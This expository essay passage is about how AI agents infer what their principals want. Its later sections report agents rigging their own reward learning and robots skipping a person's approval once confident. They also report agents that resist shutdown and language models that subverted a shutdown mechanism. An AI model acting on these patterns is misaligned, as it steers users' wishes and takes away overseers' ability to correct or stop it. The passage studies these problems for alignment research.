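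Suppose a shopping agent has found a handmade blue mug and a cheaper factory-made one. If the agent asks which one the principal wants, the principal may pick the handmade mug because that choice is easy to justify. If it asks how much extra the principal would pay for the handmade mug, the principal may name less than the price difference, which favours the factory mug. Slovic does not treat the choice as the true preference and the price as the mistake. If the principal had no preference before being asked, r has no definite value, because there is nothing for either answer to match.

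Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. He and two colleagues had earlier advised survey designers to work as architects instead of archaeologists, helping respondents build a preference they can defend. An agent could do this by setting out how the mugs differ and letting the principal weigh the differences. Slovic also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains the treatments and asks the patient to choose is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

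People's preferences can change while they are making a decision, but the changes may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that such changes had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An agent that recorded "prefers handmade" after one purchase could therefore be wrong about the next.

Insisting on an answer can also mislead the agent. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who has to choose between two options they cannot compare. The person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the agent will take them to be less rational than they are. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually force this kind of choice between two responses. A clarification question could avoid the problem by including "I can't compare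 these" among the answers.

### Plus and quus

A more radical possibility is that there is never a fact about which candidate someone meant, even for something as simple as addition. The philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument for this in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he was explaining how Wittgenstein's argument struck him and did not endorse it.

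In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never dealt with such large numbers works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, they should have answered 5. Every sum they had done before fits both functions, so 68 + 57 is a separating case.

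In earlier sections, the agent lacked information that the principal had. Kripke's sceptic assumes the person knows everything about their own past behaviour and thoughts, and asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. The person may remember a rule, such as "count the two heaps together", but "count" could have a quus-like meaning too. If nothing in a complete record picks out plus, the sceptic concludes that no fact made it true that they meant plus. The same argument applies to what the person means now, so it seems nobody means anything by their words. Kripke calls that conclusion "insane and intolerable", and philosophers have offered several ways to avoid it.

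One reply is that people mean plus because they are disposed to give the sum when someone asks. On this view, the agent can discover what a person means by asking them or by predicting their answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three difficulties. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and by the simplest version of this theory, 28 is the right answer for what they mean. Finally, what a person is disposed to say doesn't settle what they should say if they mean plus.

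Some philosophers try to repair the theory by counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed. Critics respond that someone who meant quus could be clear-headed and still answer 125 by mistake, so normal conditions do not rule out quus. An agent running errands can leave that dispute open, but it must decide when an answer is a slip. A principal's answer is weaker evidence of what they want if they are half asleep or can see only one of the mugs.

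David Lewis gives a different reply in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argues that some functions and properties are more natural than others, which means roughly that the things they cover have more in common. Quus is less natural than plus because its definition needs an extra "or". If everything a person does and thinks fits both, they mean plus, and in Lewis's words, "Addition can win by default." To mean quus, a person would have to say or think something that counted against plus, such as resolving to start "quadding" to tease philosophers.

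Lewis's view supports the kind of prior that Xu and Tenenbaum needed, which covers only a limited list of sensible candidates. A robot can ignore "a blue mug until Friday and a white one afterwards" unless the principal does something to suggest it. But "that very mug", "any blue mug" and "any mug" are all fairly natural, so Lewis's reply doesn't help the robot choose among them.

Critics doubt that some mathematical functions are more natural than others in the way that some physical properties are. They also object that people know what they mean by "plus" without first working out which function is most natural. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that naturalness matters to Lewis's account only through his theory of rationality. If that is right, the agent should favour candidates that this principal could sensibly want, which may not be the ones with the simplest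 definitions.

The philosopher George Wilson takes the sceptic's argument to show that no standard fixed in advance determines what people mean. He suggests that meaning "gets settled only over the course of time", although critics say the same sceptical challenge defeats his proposal. An agent that followed Wilson would help the principal decide whether a white mug counts, rather than try to find out what the principal had already decided.

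This approach can be right even if one doesn't accept Kripke's argument. A principal who photographed a blue mug without considering white ones may not have decided whether a white one is acceptable. The robot should then ask "would a white one do?" rather than "which did you mean?", because the second question invites the principal to invent an earlier intention.

### When nothing matches the principal's concept

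A principal can also have a definite wish about something that the agent cannot find in the world, which is the main subject of Wentworth's essay. People care about things they infer instead of observing directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In a statistical model, these are latent variables. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is how to match the latent variables in a person's model to things in the world, or in the agent's model. Trees are fairly easy to match, because they form a pattern that even an alien could recognise and use to make predictions. But someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just want to believe that they are, and there are no ghosts for the agent to help.

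If the agent adopts the person's model of the world, it will share their mistakes and predict badly, but its own model may not represent what the person cares about. For example, a robot asked to fetch "my lucky mug" may know the colour, position and owner of every mug in the kitchen but have no variable for luck.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person could answer yes or no, based on what the altruist seems to mean. Or they could explain that souls are not what matters and talk about moral status instead, but they might lose the altruist's attention. A commenter objects that moral status may be as confused a concept as the soul.

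Another commenter thinks the problem is less serious for language models, because they learn from human writing and understand words like "unicorn" that refer to nothing. A language model would know what people mean by a lucky mug, and could guess that it is the one the principal uses before exams. This knowledge doesn't help if the wish depends on a false belief. Suppose the principal wants the mug that belonged to their grandmother, but the maker's mark shows it is only five years old. The robot should say so and let the principal decide whether they still want it.

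### Steering the answer

The agent may also have a reason to prefer one answer to another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. It builds on Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which describes agents that select their own future values.

In the 2020 paper's example, a child adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child that maximises its eventual reward will ask the mother. It will do so even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 in either career, because 9 is still more than 1. Asking the father would then score higher under both reward functions (10 instead of 9 for the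 banker's, and 1 instead of 0 for the doctor's), but it would leave the child with the doctor's reward function and a reward of only 1.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. Let P(R | h) be the probability of reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the sum

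Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R

over all histories and reward functions is the same for every policy π. The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother leads to the banker's reward and asking the father leads to the doctor's.

A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. Facts about the environment, μ, then determine how likely each reward function is, and the agent can only learn what those facts are:

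P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

If the parents are sure to agree on one of two careers, but the child doesn't know which, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent independently has a 50% chance of saying "banker", the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The child's choice of whom to ask doesn't change the chance of hearing "banker", but it determines the answer when the parents disagree.

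Armstrong, Leike and colleagues trained simple agents in a 12-square grid, where an agent could visit either parent and then collect money (worth 10) or a stethoscope (worth 1). Each turn subtracted 0.1 from the reward. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A "counterfactual" agent pursued the goal she would name if asked, whether or not it asked her.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
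|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it can predict her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for a household robot. The agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, it counted the money at half its value, which was still more than the stethoscope was worth. Similarly, a robot that expects to hear "I want that very mug, and it's in the loft" might do better, by its own estimate, if it brings a mug from the kitchen without asking.

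The counterfactual agent avoids this because it cannot change what the mother would have said under a fixed procedure. The Ask-to-Act robot was safe for a similar reason, since its designers had chosen the right cup beforehand and no question could make a different cup right. A real principal comes with no such answer chosen beforehand, and constructed preferences make it harder to supply one. In the road safety problem, an agent could get either programme approved by choosing which of the two forms of the question to ask. Deciding the form in advance would stop the agent from choosing the more convenient one, but the principal's answer would still depend on the form.

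Armstrong, Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are hard to meet. If people can modify the learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process may also require exact definitions of things like "asking" and "parent". Their theorems and grid experiments show what certain objectives reward, but don't measure how often real assistants steer their users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods, including those for recommender systems, most resemble objectives that reward a system for changing what its users want. The paper examines eight other ways to define alignment when preferences change, and suggests that there may be no definitive way to say which outcome is best.

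### When the agent stops deferring

An agent that is unsure what the principal wants has a reason to let the principal overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is about to throw away the mug it thinks the principal meant, and there is an 80% chance that it has the right one. Throwing away the right mug is worth 10, and throwing away the wrong one is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the principal always decides correctly, waiting for the decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot should wait.

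Now suppose the principal makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Waiting is then worth 6.8, still better than acting. But if the robot is 98% sure it has the right mug, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting only 8.78, so it goes ahead without permission. The robot switches from waiting to acting at about 95% confidence. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains, the decision depends on how much the agent trusts its own judgement and the person's.

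This is the basis of a dispute between MIRI and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes in plain language. CHAI's researchers favour assistance games, in which an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are. MIRI objects that the agent will eventually have learned all it can. It will then average over any remaining uncertainty and act as though it had a fixed goal, with no further reason to defer. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off even before it has finished learning, because it expects to do better by staying on to finish.

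Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent doesn't need to defer once it has correctly learned what people want. They worry about an agent that is confidently wrong, which they attribute mainly to a bad choice of initial candidates. They recommend giving every possible goal some probability and keeping some uncertainty however much the agent learns. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write down such a list, and that deference was supposed to protect people when the list was wrong. The KWIK learner, for example, brought a chipped mug because no candidate on its list mentioned chips. If the principal then objected, an agent with no remaining doubt would have to treat the objection as a mistake.

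Deference can fail for other reasons too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the off-switch result requires well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. It also summarises work by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who cannot see everything it sees. For example, a robot that has noticed a crack may not leave the decision to a principal who hasn't. Telling the principal more does not always help, since the paper proves that an agent sometimes has reason to defer less when the person is better informed.

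Some proposals do not depend on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes one by Thornley, whose agent would have no preference between running for longer and running for less time. Benavoli and colleagues give absolute priority to an instruction to shut down, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. They cite an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

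Absolute priority makes more sense for "stop" than for an answer to a clarification question. If the robot is holding a mug over the bin, obeying a mistaken "stop" only delays the job, but obeying a mistaken "yes, that one" could destroy the wrong mug. The robot should therefore treat the answer as evidence and check again if it has reason to doubt it.
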